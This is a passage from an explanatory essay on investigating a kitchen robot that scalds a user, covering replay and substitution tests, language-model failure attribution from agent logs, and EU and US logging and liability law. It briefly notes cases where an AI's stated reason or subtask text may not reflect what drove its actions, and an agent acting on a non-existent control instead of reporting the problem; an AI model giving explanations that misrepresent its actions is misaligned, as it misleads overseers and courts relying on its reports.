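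Replacing the planner's output with correct targets is a more direct test of the controller. Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, did this with LeWorldModel, a small model that predicts how a scene will change, so that software can choose actions by their predicted results. They added an upper level that sets intermediate targets, or subgoals, in the form of numbers. On a simulated task of pushing a block to a goal 50 steps away, the success rates were:

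| Source of the subgoals | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The new upper level | 38.7% |
| Correct subgoals from recorded runs | 73.3% |
| No subgoals | 52.7% |

Correct subgoals nearly doubled the success rate, so the upper level was the main problem, and the system did better without it. But 26.7% of attempts failed even with correct subgoals, so the lower level also had a weakness, which an investigator who examined only the upper level would have missed.

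Hu and colleagues tested the planning half by replacing the controller with a script that used the simulator's exact data and carried out almost any suitable command. With the full planning system, the robot succeeded about 95% of the time on difficult long tasks. Removing components such as the planner's memory or its description of the scene could reduce this to nearly zero. Since the script rarely failed to carry out a suitable command, the failures must have come from the planner or from the way its commands reached the controller.

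That last possibility matters because the script did nothing if it couldn't find the verbs and nouns it expected in a command, whereas a learned controller would have tried something. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) has a clearer example of a replacement causing its own failures. With scripted execution, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded as a planner in 77.8% of attempts. In one task, the robot had to press a button at the right moment, but the script's "remain static" skill stopped the clock just before that moment, so the planner could not succeed by waiting.

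One way to check for such problems is to replace both the planner and the controller at once. *PAIR* (2026), a study of a household robot, tested three combinations: correct plans with the robot's own controller, the robot's own planner with scripted movements, and correct plans with scripted movements. The last combination succeeded in all 40 attempts, which shows that the tasks were possible and the replacements worked together. Without that result, failures in the other two tests could have been caused by the test setup rather than the robot.

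How much of this an investigator could repeat after an accident depends on whether the test needs the scene to respond to the robot.

| Test | What an investigator could do after the burn |
|---|---|
| Score each part from reset states (Gao and colleagues) | Score the planner on the recorded images. Testing execution needs a simulated or rebuilt kitchen |
| Give the controller correct targets (Caselli and colleagues) | Compute one action chunk from the recorded inputs. Testing a whole movement needs a simulated or rebuilt kitchen |
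| Use a near-perfect controller (Hu and colleagues) | Run a script in simulation, or have a person steer the arm in a rebuilt kitchen |

Investigators could build a simple copy of the kitchen with the same model of robot, a similar table, a mug of cold water and a dummy arm. A person with a handheld controller could then carry out the planner's commands in place of the low-level stage. If the person can follow "pick up the mug" without spilling anything, the command did not make the spill inevitable. The person would have to follow the commands literally, because anyone using common sense would notice that the mug was full and leave it alone.

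The same setup could distinguish a bad grip from a bad lift. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grasp-Then-Plan with Failure Attribution*, note that a failure caused by the grip often looks like a failure of the movement that follows. They hold the grip fixed and run the rest of the task many times, changing only the random seed or adding small disturbances. If the robot usually succeeds from that grip, the movement probably caused the failed run. If it usually fails and the object slips or drops, the grip is the more likely cause. To investigate the burn, an investigator could start the robot with its gripper on the mug exactly as recorded and count how often the water spilled.

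### The scalding, replayed

This worked example uses invented numbers and changes one detail of the story. Suppose the recorder shows that the controller commanded the wrist to turn 31 degrees and that the wrist did so. The hardware followed the command, so the investigator needs to know why the controller produced it.

The investigator has a simulated copy of the kitchen, the original version of the controller and the data needed for replay. The investigator runs the controller 200 times on the recorded text, "pick up the mug", with fresh random noise each time, and the tea spills on the woman's simulated arm in 62 of the runs. The investigator then runs it another 200 times with a safe substitute, "pick up the plate". The table shows two possible results.

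| Result | Spills with "pick up the mug" | Spills with "pick up the plate" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text makes little difference | 62 of 200 (31%) | 58 of 200 (29%) | 2 points, give or take 9 |
| The text makes a large difference | 62 of 200 (31%) | 6 of 200 (3%) | 28 points, give or take 7 |

The margins are 95% confidence intervals from the usual formula for comparing two proportions:

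$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two spill rates and $n$ is 200. For rates of 31% and 29%, the margin is 0.09, or 9 percentage points.

If there are still 58 spills with the safe text, the planner's command probably had little to do with the burn. The planner may still have chosen badly, but choosing the plate would have done little to protect her. The investigator should focus on why the controller spills tea whatever the command. It may have learned to take the mug first in every scene like this one, or it may be acting on the user's own instruction, "clear the table". Video of the replays would help show whether the arm ignores the command or reaches for the plate and knocks the mug over, which are faults that need different repairs.

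With a margin of 9 points, however, the text could still have caused as many as 11 spills in every 100 runs. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 1,800 runs for each text. The investigator can instead use the same 200 sets of random noise for both texts and compare the runs in pairs, which needs far fewer runs. Suppose 55 sets lead to a spill with both texts, 7 only with "pick up the mug" and 3 only with "pick up the plate". The totals are still 62 and 58, but the margin shrinks to about 3 points because most of the chance variation is now the same for both texts.

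If the safe text leaves only 6 spills, the choice of the mug contributed to the burn, since choosing the plate would have prevented about nine in ten of the spills. The investigator should then check whether the planner had information about the tea. The controller may also be at fault. With the same command, it avoided a spill in 138 of 200 runs but spilled in the other 62, so a better controller might have followed that command without burning anyone.

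The substitute command also affects what the test shows. "Pick up the plate" tests whether the choice of object mattered. "Pick up the mug and keep it level" would test whether a more careful command would have helped, and "lift the mug", a paraphrase, would show the effect of wording alone.

### Where a replay can mislead

The simulation may be wrong. If the simulated mug is too slippery or the tea slops over the rim too easily, both spill counts will be wrong, and the difference between them could be too large or too small. Investigators can repeat the test with different amounts of friction and tea to see whether the conclusion holds. They should also compare the simulated movements with the recorded one. If none of the 200 replays comes close to how the real wrist turned, the simulation probably lacks something important.

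Huang and colleagues point out that many simulators pause while the model computes, which hides faults caused by slow decisions. In their tests of physical execution, a request to GPT-6 Astra took 9.2 seconds on average, while the hardest version of one task allowed 2.6 seconds to press a lit button. The model often succeeded at that task because the simulation paused while it computed. In a real kitchen, the woman's arm would keep moving while the robot computed, so the simulated arm has to keep moving too.

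A substitute command may also be unlike anything in the controller's training data. Hu and colleagues trained a version of π0.5 further on a single instruction. It then responded less well to other instructions, which cut the success rate of the robot that used it from 73.3% to 32.0%. With such a controller, "do not touch the mug" might make the arm stop or wander. There would be fewer spills, and the planner's original command would look more important than it was. It is safer to choose substitutes from the robot's past logs and to count how often the robot carries them out. If the arm picks up the plate in 180 of the 200 runs, it is following the command, but if it mostly hangs in the air, the command has only disrupted its movement.

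Some accidents need two faults at once. Suppose the planner sends the arm to a full mug without asking, and the controller tilts heavy mugs as it lifts them. An investigator who replaces each part separately and then both might get these invented results:

| | Recorded controller | Careful controller |
|---|---|---|
| "Pick up the mug" | 62 spills | 4 spills |
| "Pick up the plate" | 6 spills | 2 spills |

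Replacing the text prevents 56 spills and replacing the controller prevents 58. These add up to 114, but there were only 62 spills to prevent, so the burn can't be divided into a percentage caused by each part. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, also found that several different repairs could each fix the same failure in software agents. The opposite problem occurs when either fault is enough to cause a spill. Replacing one part then changes very little, so neither appears to be at fault until the investigator replaces both.

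A harmless command can also accompany a dangerous movement. Suppose the recorded command was "pick up the plate", and the arm went to the plate but knocked over a mug on the way. The command suits the scene and the motion matches the command, so the planner appears to have worked correctly. Yet replacing the command with "pick up the fork" might send the arm another way and prevent nearly every spill. Such a large drop in spills would show that the original command contributed to the accident, but not that it was wrong. An investigator who looked only at spill counts would blame a sensible command. The investigator should also examine the arm's path, including how close it came to the mug and whether the controller could have taken a safer route.

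Hindsight affects all of these judgements. Anyone who knows about the burn will find "pick up the mug" reckless, even if the robot produced the same line on 300 other mornings and nobody minded. One remedy is to limit the record to the information the robot had at 08:14, mix it with records from ordinary mornings, and ask reviewers which commands look unsafe. Investigators should also write down their substitute commands before running any replays, because otherwise they could try twenty and report only the one that made the planner look worst.

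### Can a language model find the fault from the log?

Replays take time, and a home robot can produce thousands of lines of text in a day, so an investigator might ask a language model to find the failure in the log. Researchers have tested this mainly on software agents. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, and people marked the agent and step responsible for each failure. The best automated method named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2%.

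Models have improved since then. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), published in October, reports newer results on the same collection. The short logs average 9 steps and the long ones 29.

| Model | Right agent, short logs | Right step, short logs | Right agent, long logs | Right step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
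| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

The percentages are consistent with a set of only 28 long logs, where 35.7% would be ten logs, so the differences between models mean little. But the models were much better at naming the agent than the step. For a robot, the equivalent would be correctly blaming the planner but picking the wrong line. That could be enough for a manufacturer to decide which team should look at the fault, but a substitution test needs the exact line.

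Long logs are hard to diagnose failures from, partly because the relevant evidence can be far from the visible failure. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) reports that language models tend to settle early on a plausible diagnosis and leave the rest of the log unexamined. A smaller model that kept searching could do better than a larger one from the same family that didn't. In the kitchen, a model might stop at "pick up the mug" and never reach the entry from twenty minutes earlier that put "mug: empty" into the robot's memory.

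More complete logs make the failed part much easier to find. Chen and colleagues tested language models on 220 failures of software agents, using logs of each component's inputs and outputs. Their best method that used only the logs named the right component 65.9% of the time and the right step 30.3% of the time. With only the outputs, these figures fell to about 54% and 17%. The subtask text is an output, so a language model would have the same disadvantage with a robot log that contains little else.

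Knowing the correct answer to the task helped the models as well. Without it, their accuracy in identifying the faulty step fell from 30.3% to 26.1%. Letting a method rerun the system from the suspect step raised accuracy to 33.3%, a modest gain for considerable extra work.

Some of the apparent errors may come from the answer key. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of Zhang and colleagues' cases and considered the correct answer uncertain in 14. In some, the system had made several attempts at the task, each with its own mistake. In others, two agents shared the fault. For example, one agent told another to click on a control that didn't exist, and the second clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. It would be just as hard to divide the blame between a robot's planner that asks for an impossible grasp and a controller that grabs the nearest object.

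Ma and colleagues therefore treat a language model's diagnosis as a hypothesis. Their system edits the suspect instruction or plan, reruns the task from that point and checks whether the result improves. It turned 18% to 28% of failed attempts into successes on two sets of tasks, and it confirmed or refuted 30% to 60% of the diagnoses. An investigator could similarly use a language model to list several suspect lines for substitution tests, though many diagnoses would probably remain undecided, as they did for Ma and colleagues.

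## Can the log show who is responsible?

If the replays show that the kitchen robot's controller tilts full mugs whatever the planner writes, the investigator has found the part that failed, but not the person or company that should be held responsible for the burn. People decided what to train the controller on, how fast the arm could move and when to service the robot, and the log holds only some of the evidence about those decisions.

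### From a faulty part to an accountable person

The same controller error could have very different causes. The manufacturer may have trained the controller without any hot drinks. An integrator, a company that combines parts from several suppliers into a working robot, may have set the arm's speed limit too high. Whoever maintains the robot may have skipped a camera calibration, so the controller miscalculated the mug's position. Or the woman may have asked for something the instructions warned against.

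| Possible origin | What the robot's log could show | What only other records could show |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's training data | The model version, and enough data to replay the tilt | What the demonstrations contained, what the company tested and what it knew |
| Integrator's settings | The speed limit that morning, and when it last changed | Who chose the limit, and what the manufacturer had recommended |
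| Skipped maintenance | Camera errors that grew over several weeks | Who had agreed to service the robot, and whether anyone sent a reminder |
| User's instruction | "Clear the table", and the time | What the manual, the advertising and the salesperson had told her |

The log is much better evidence of the robot's condition than of what people knew. One manufacturer might have counted spills before release, found that the arm tipped one full mug in three, and sold the robot anyway. Another might have tested hundreds of mugs and missed a fault that appears only with an unusual handle. Their robots would produce the same log, but most people would judge the two manufacturers very differently. An investigator would need test reports, internal emails and earlier complaints to tell them apart.

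Settings and maintenance leave more traces on the robot itself. If the recorder stores each settings change with the account that made it, an investigator can see that someone at the integrator doubled the speed limit in March. The log still wouldn't show whether the manufacturer had approved the change.

### How blame falls on the nearest person

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" after studying serious accidents in aviation, the nuclear industry and self-driving cars. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator in a moral crumple zone absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Winfield and colleagues quote Elish's explanation that operators take the blame for errors they did not fully control because of a mismatch between control and responsibility.

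The operator of Uber's test car in Tempe is a partial example. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, while prosecutors did not charge Uber. She had been looking away from the road, so she deserved some of the blame, but she had not designed the software or chosen to delay its braking.

A home user has even less control. Winfield and colleagues point out that operators of industrial robots have to take training courses and follow strict safety rules, while people are expected to use a social robot with about as much preparation as they would need to use a dishwasher.

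A log can make this problem worse. It records "Clear the table" in the woman's own words, with a timestamp. The controller's tendency to tilt heavy mugs is hard to see among the 800 numbers in each action chunk, and the log doesn't show that nobody tested the controller with hot drinks. An insurance assessor who reads the log could easily conclude that she caused her own burn by giving the order before she had finished her tea. The draft EBB standard has a field for the user's command but none for the model's known limits.

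Subtask text offers her some protection from blame. "Pick up the mug" shows that the robot's planner chose the mug, since she mentioned only the table. Subtask text is therefore worth recording even on a robot whose arm sometimes does not follow it. The manufacturer should also store the version of the instructions she received, a list of the model's known limits, and any warning the robot gave her. Any report that quotes her command should include these records.

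### Why aviation keeps learning and blame apart

Aviation accident investigators work to prevent future accidents. According to Winfield and colleagues, information collected in major investigations may be used only to improve safety, not to punish individuals or pursue legal claims. Many airlines and hospitals have a similar rule for their safety teams, which work separately from line managers and keep what they learn out of disciplinary proceedings.

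A mechanic who expects to lose her job for admitting a mistake may keep quiet, and the same mistake could then bring down another aircraft. Much of the useful information also concerns minor events that nobody would hear about unless staff reported them. Staff in the English National Health Service report more than 2 million safety incidents a year, of which only about 50,000 cause moderate or severe harm or death. Few people would report the others if each report could be used against them.

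Safety investigations are only partly separate from court cases, because courts can get some of the facts that investigators collect. EU aviation law allows a court or another competent authority to release protected records if the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations. US law keeps the NTSB's accident report out of lawsuits for damages, but courts can admit its investigators' factual reports. Both systems mainly protect candid statements and the investigators' conclusions.

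Winfield and Jirotka meant the ethical black box to serve both purposes from the start, but their team took its method of investigation from an industry that keeps accountability out of its investigations. If the kitchen robot's manufacturer helps an investigator discover that the robot's controller spills tea in 31% of replays, it also gives the injured woman's lawyer a strong case. The manufacturer may therefore send the investigator its lawyers instead of the engineers who know how the controller works.

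Copying aviation's rule would not solve this on its own. Aviation has public agencies that investigate accidents and publish what they find, so a family can learn what happened even if a court can't use every document. If lawmakers barred courts from using home robots' logs before setting up a similar agency for robots, the woman might never find out why the robot burned her.

### Should a court see the same log?

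The case for letting courts use the log is that an injured person may have no other record of what the robot did. The log can settle a dispute between witnesses, as it did in the mock accident with the falling box, and it could equally clear a manufacturer whose robot worked properly.

There are good arguments against using the log to assign responsibility. A company that expects a court to read its logs has a reason to record less where the law allows it. The log also puts the household's privacy at risk, because a manufacturer defending itself may want to search weeks of records of family life for signs that the user was careless.

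A readable log can also mislead a judge, who may take "The mug is empty" as the robot's reason for lifting the mug even if those words had no effect on the arm.

Aviation's argument for secrecy is mostly that people would otherwise be less willing to talk. A recorder stores the same torque values whether or not a judge will see them, so a rule that protects interviews doesn't have to cover the log. It seems reasonable to give courts the raw log but not the witness interviews or the safety investigators' analysis. Anyone who claims that a line of text caused a movement should also have to support the claim with a substitution test. A manufacturer could still record as little as possible under this arrangement, and preventing that would take a legal duty to record.

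### What EU law requires a robot to record

The closest thing to such a duty for robots is in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. For machines "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy, it requires control systems that can record data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems. The data must be kept for one year after collection.

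A second duty applies to machinery in general. The control system must log interventions and each version of safety software uploaded after the machine went on the market. The log must cover the five years after each upload. It could show that a new version of the kitchen robot's safety filter was uploaded the night before the burn.

Both duties exist "exclusively" to show a national authority, at its reasoned request, that the machine meets the regulation's safety requirements. The regulation gives an injured person no right to the data. It is less clear whether "exclusively" would stop a court from ordering a manufacturer to hand the data over. The word could limit what anyone may do with the data, or only the reason for collecting it. Courts have not had a chance to decide because the duties do not apply yet.

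Most subtask text probably falls outside the one-year duty. The kitchen robot's safety filter is a safety system because it is designed to block dangerous movements, while the planner chooses the next step. If the manufacturer relied on the planner to keep the arm away from hot drinks, an authority could argue that the planner also performed a safety function. Even then, the regulation doesn't prescribe a format, so the manufacturer might comply by storing a numerical code instead of the text.

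One provision comes close to describing intermediate language. Where relevant, these machines must communicate their planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way, "such as what it is going to do and why". The provision does not require a record of those plans or address whether the stated reason influenced the movement. A robot that announced "I am moving the mug because it is empty" would appear to comply, even if the sentence had no effect on the arm.

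#### The AI Act and the 2026 delay

The EU's AI Act has a broader logging rule. *Article 12*, as published by the European Commission, requires AI systems classed as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, or to monitoring the system in use. Only for remote biometric identification does the article list the minimum details to log, such as the dates and times of each use and the database searched. It doesn't mention reasoning or subtask text, although an authority could decide that some text is relevant to a risk.

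Under the rule reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, the provider, usually the company that developed the system, must keep these logs for at least six months if they are under its control. If the only copy is on a robot in someone's kitchen, the provider could argue that the rule doesn't apply. The householder is unlikely to have a duty to keep the logs either, because the definitions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* exclude people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes from "deployers", the users who have legal obligations under the Act.

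None of these logging duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for some high-risk systems and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In July 2026 the European Union adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), companies can keep selling a model already on the market before the relevant date, with no new obligations, as long as its design does not change significantly.

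Under the Omnibus, most of the AI Act, including Article 12, no longer applies directly to machinery, to avoid overlap with the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the Act's rules on logging, keeping logs and reporting serious incidents. These must apply by 2 August 2028. The details could therefore still change, and the Commission could specify what a robot must record about its decisions.

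Companies also lack guidance on which incidents to report. The Commission consulted on a draft in September 2025 but had not published the final version when the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, described the new dates in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

| Duty | What the robot or company must record | Minimum period | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, decision data | Safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems | One year after collection | 20 January 2027 |
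| Machinery Regulation, software log | Interventions and uploaded versions of safety software | Five years after each upload | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk AI in other regulated products | Events relevant to risks and monitoring | Six months, for logs the provider controls | 2 August 2028 |
| New AI requirements for machinery | For the Commission to specify, reflecting the AI Act | For the Commission to specify | By 2 August 2028 |

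#### The gap for robots in homes

A home robot may be exempt from the first two duties. The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them. A kitchen robot with Wi-Fi could well count as such an appliance, as a dishwasher does, although the drafters did not have humanoids in mind. The same robot built for a café would probably have to record its safety decisions. It would be odd for the law to require less of a robot that works around a family than of one that works around trained staff.

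The AI Act could still apply to the home robot through the rules on radio equipment. But it generally treats AI in a product as high-risk only if an outside body must assess that product before sale, and many home robots may not meet this condition. So EU law may not require the kitchen robot to keep any record of its decisions. Even for robots that these laws clearly cover, none of the current texts expressly requires a company to keep subtask text or reasoning traces.

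### How the rules for cars compare

The Machinery Regulation excludes cars, which have more specific recorder rules. Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 has required event data recorders in new types of car since July 2022 and in all new cars since July 2024. The recorder stores data such as speed, braking and the state of the safety systems from just before, during and just after a collision. The driver can't switch it off, and the data must be anonymised and protected against manipulation. National authorities may use the data only for accident research and analysis.

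In the United States, by contrast, federal rules do not require carmakers to install a recorder, but they set minimum contents for any recorder they do install. A 2015 law makes the data the property of the car's owner or lessee, and other people generally need that person's consent or a court order to retrieve it. A rule like this would help the woman in the kitchen more than the European one, because she could have an expert read the log before deciding whether to sue.

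UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires cars to log when the system was switched on or off and when it prompted the driver to take over. This helps establish whether the person or the system was driving, which bears on who is accountable. The equivalent for a home robot would be a record of whether each command came from the user, the planner or a person controlling the robot remotely.

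These car rules don't require a record of how the software interpreted the scene, such as the one Uber kept for its own engineers. A lawmaker could still borrow their method of listing the items that every recorder must store. An inspector can check compliance with a fixed list more easily than with a general duty to record "events". For robots, the list could include each subtask and the action chunk computed from it, and the lawmaker would have to update the list as designs change.

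### What the scalded woman could demand

Her claim for compensation would depend on when the robot went on the market. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected in May. Claims over older products stay under the 1985 directive. According to the new directive's recitals, which set out the reasons for it, a substantial software update counts as putting the modified product on the market at the time of the update. An older robot with a completely new controller might therefore come under the new rules.

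The woman would have to prove that the robot was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. She would not have to prove that anybody was careless, so she could win without finding out who in the company made which decision.

She also wouldn't have to work out whether the planner or the controller failed. If one company built the robot and another supplied a defective controller, both can be liable for her whole loss, and they can then dispute how to split the cost between them. Which part failed may therefore matter more to the companies than to her. Even if the log clearly showed that the controller was at fault, its supplier might not have to pay, because a robot maker can agree in advance not to recover money from a small software supplier.

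#### Getting hold of the log

The directive gives her a right to evidence only once she has started a court case. She must first present enough facts to make her claim plausible, which could include medical records, a photograph of the table and her own account. The court must then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence that it has. She could ask for:

- the subtask text, images, action chunks and motor data from around 08:14
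- the versions of the planner, controller and safety filter, and any recent updates
- the results of tests with full mugs or hot liquids
- earlier complaints about spills

The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees them. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, so she could ask for a plot of the wrist's angle instead of a file of numbers. According to the recitals, the manufacturer may have to create new documents by compiling or classifying the evidence it holds. That wording doesn't clearly cover running 200 replays with a different command. She might need her own expert and access to the model, which the court would have to consider separately.

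If a company outside the case runs the planner remotely, the claimant would have to rely on national law to get the planner's records, because the directive doesn't regulate disclosure by such companies. She could instead sue the company as the maker of a defective component, if she had grounds.

#### When the log is missing

If the manufacturer has the log and fails to disclose it as required, the court must presume that the robot was defective, although the manufacturer can try to rebut this. The court must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. The recitals apply this second rule to a product that lacks logging equipment required by law.

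The presumption does not help if no law required a log and the recorder overwrote the data before anyone asked for it, because the manufacturer would then have nothing to disclose. The gap for household appliances could hurt her most here, since a company that recorded nothing might be better off than one that recorded everything and lost it.

She would have other ways to make her case. The court must presume a defect if she shows that an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the harm. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes. A robot that pours hot tea on someone while clearing a table seems fairly similar, though the manufacturer might reply that she reached across at the wrong moment.

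The standard of proof is also lower when technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove. The claimant then only has to show that the defect or link is likely. The recitals mention machine learning as a reason for such difficulty, and say that a claimant need not explain the AI system's specific characteristics. A manufacturer without a log would find it harder to rebut the claimant's case, which gives it some reason to keep one.

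#### What a mismatch would prove

The text in her case matched the movement, but a different log could have shown a mismatch.

| What the log and video show | What this would support | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| "Pick up the plate", but the arm lifts the mug and spills the tea | The robot did not carry out its own command, which is good evidence of a defect | Which company supplied the faulty part, and whether anyone knew about the fault |
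| "Pick up the mug", and the arm lifts the mug and spills the tea | The robot handled a hot drink unsafely | Whether the planner, the controller or both were at fault |
| "Pick up the mug", but the safety filter stops the arm, and she knocks the mug over herself | The filter overrode the command, as its designers intended | Whether the arm stopped in a safe place |

In the first case, the mismatch would help her show that the robot was defective. The court could then presume that the defect caused her burn, because burns are a typical result of a robot grabbing and spilling hot drinks by mistake. The last case shows that a mismatch is not always a defect, since a robot that refuses to follow a dangerous line of its own text may be working as it should.

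A match would not clear the manufacturer. The manufacturer sold her the planner and the controller as one product, so it gains little by proving that the controller carried out the planner's instructions. If it relied on a reassuring line such as "keep the mug level", she could ask for evidence that the line had any effect on the wrist.

The manufacturer might also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect when it sold the robot. This defence depends on the most advanced knowledge available at the time, not on what the company knew. Researchers have already published many tests in which controllers ignored their commands, so it would be hard to argue that this type of fault was undiscoverable. However, she could not prove a defect just by showing that the manufacturer later released a better controller. This makes it a little safer for companies to learn from accidents, because repairing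 a fault is not in itself an admission.

The manufacturer could still cite her own instruction, "clear the table", to argue that she was partly at fault, in which case the directive allows a court to reduce or refuse compensation. If a visitor had given the instruction, the visitor's mistake would not normally reduce what the manufacturer owed her. The log should therefore identify who spoke, where it can do so reliably. Her lawyer should also ask what warnings the robot gave about hot drinks.

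She has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the harm, the defect and the company responsible. The legal minimum for keeping a log is one year under the Machinery Regulation and will be six months under the AI Act, if either applies to her robot. The log could therefore be deleted long before her time to sue runs out, so she should write to the manufacturer as soon as possible and ask it to preserve the log.
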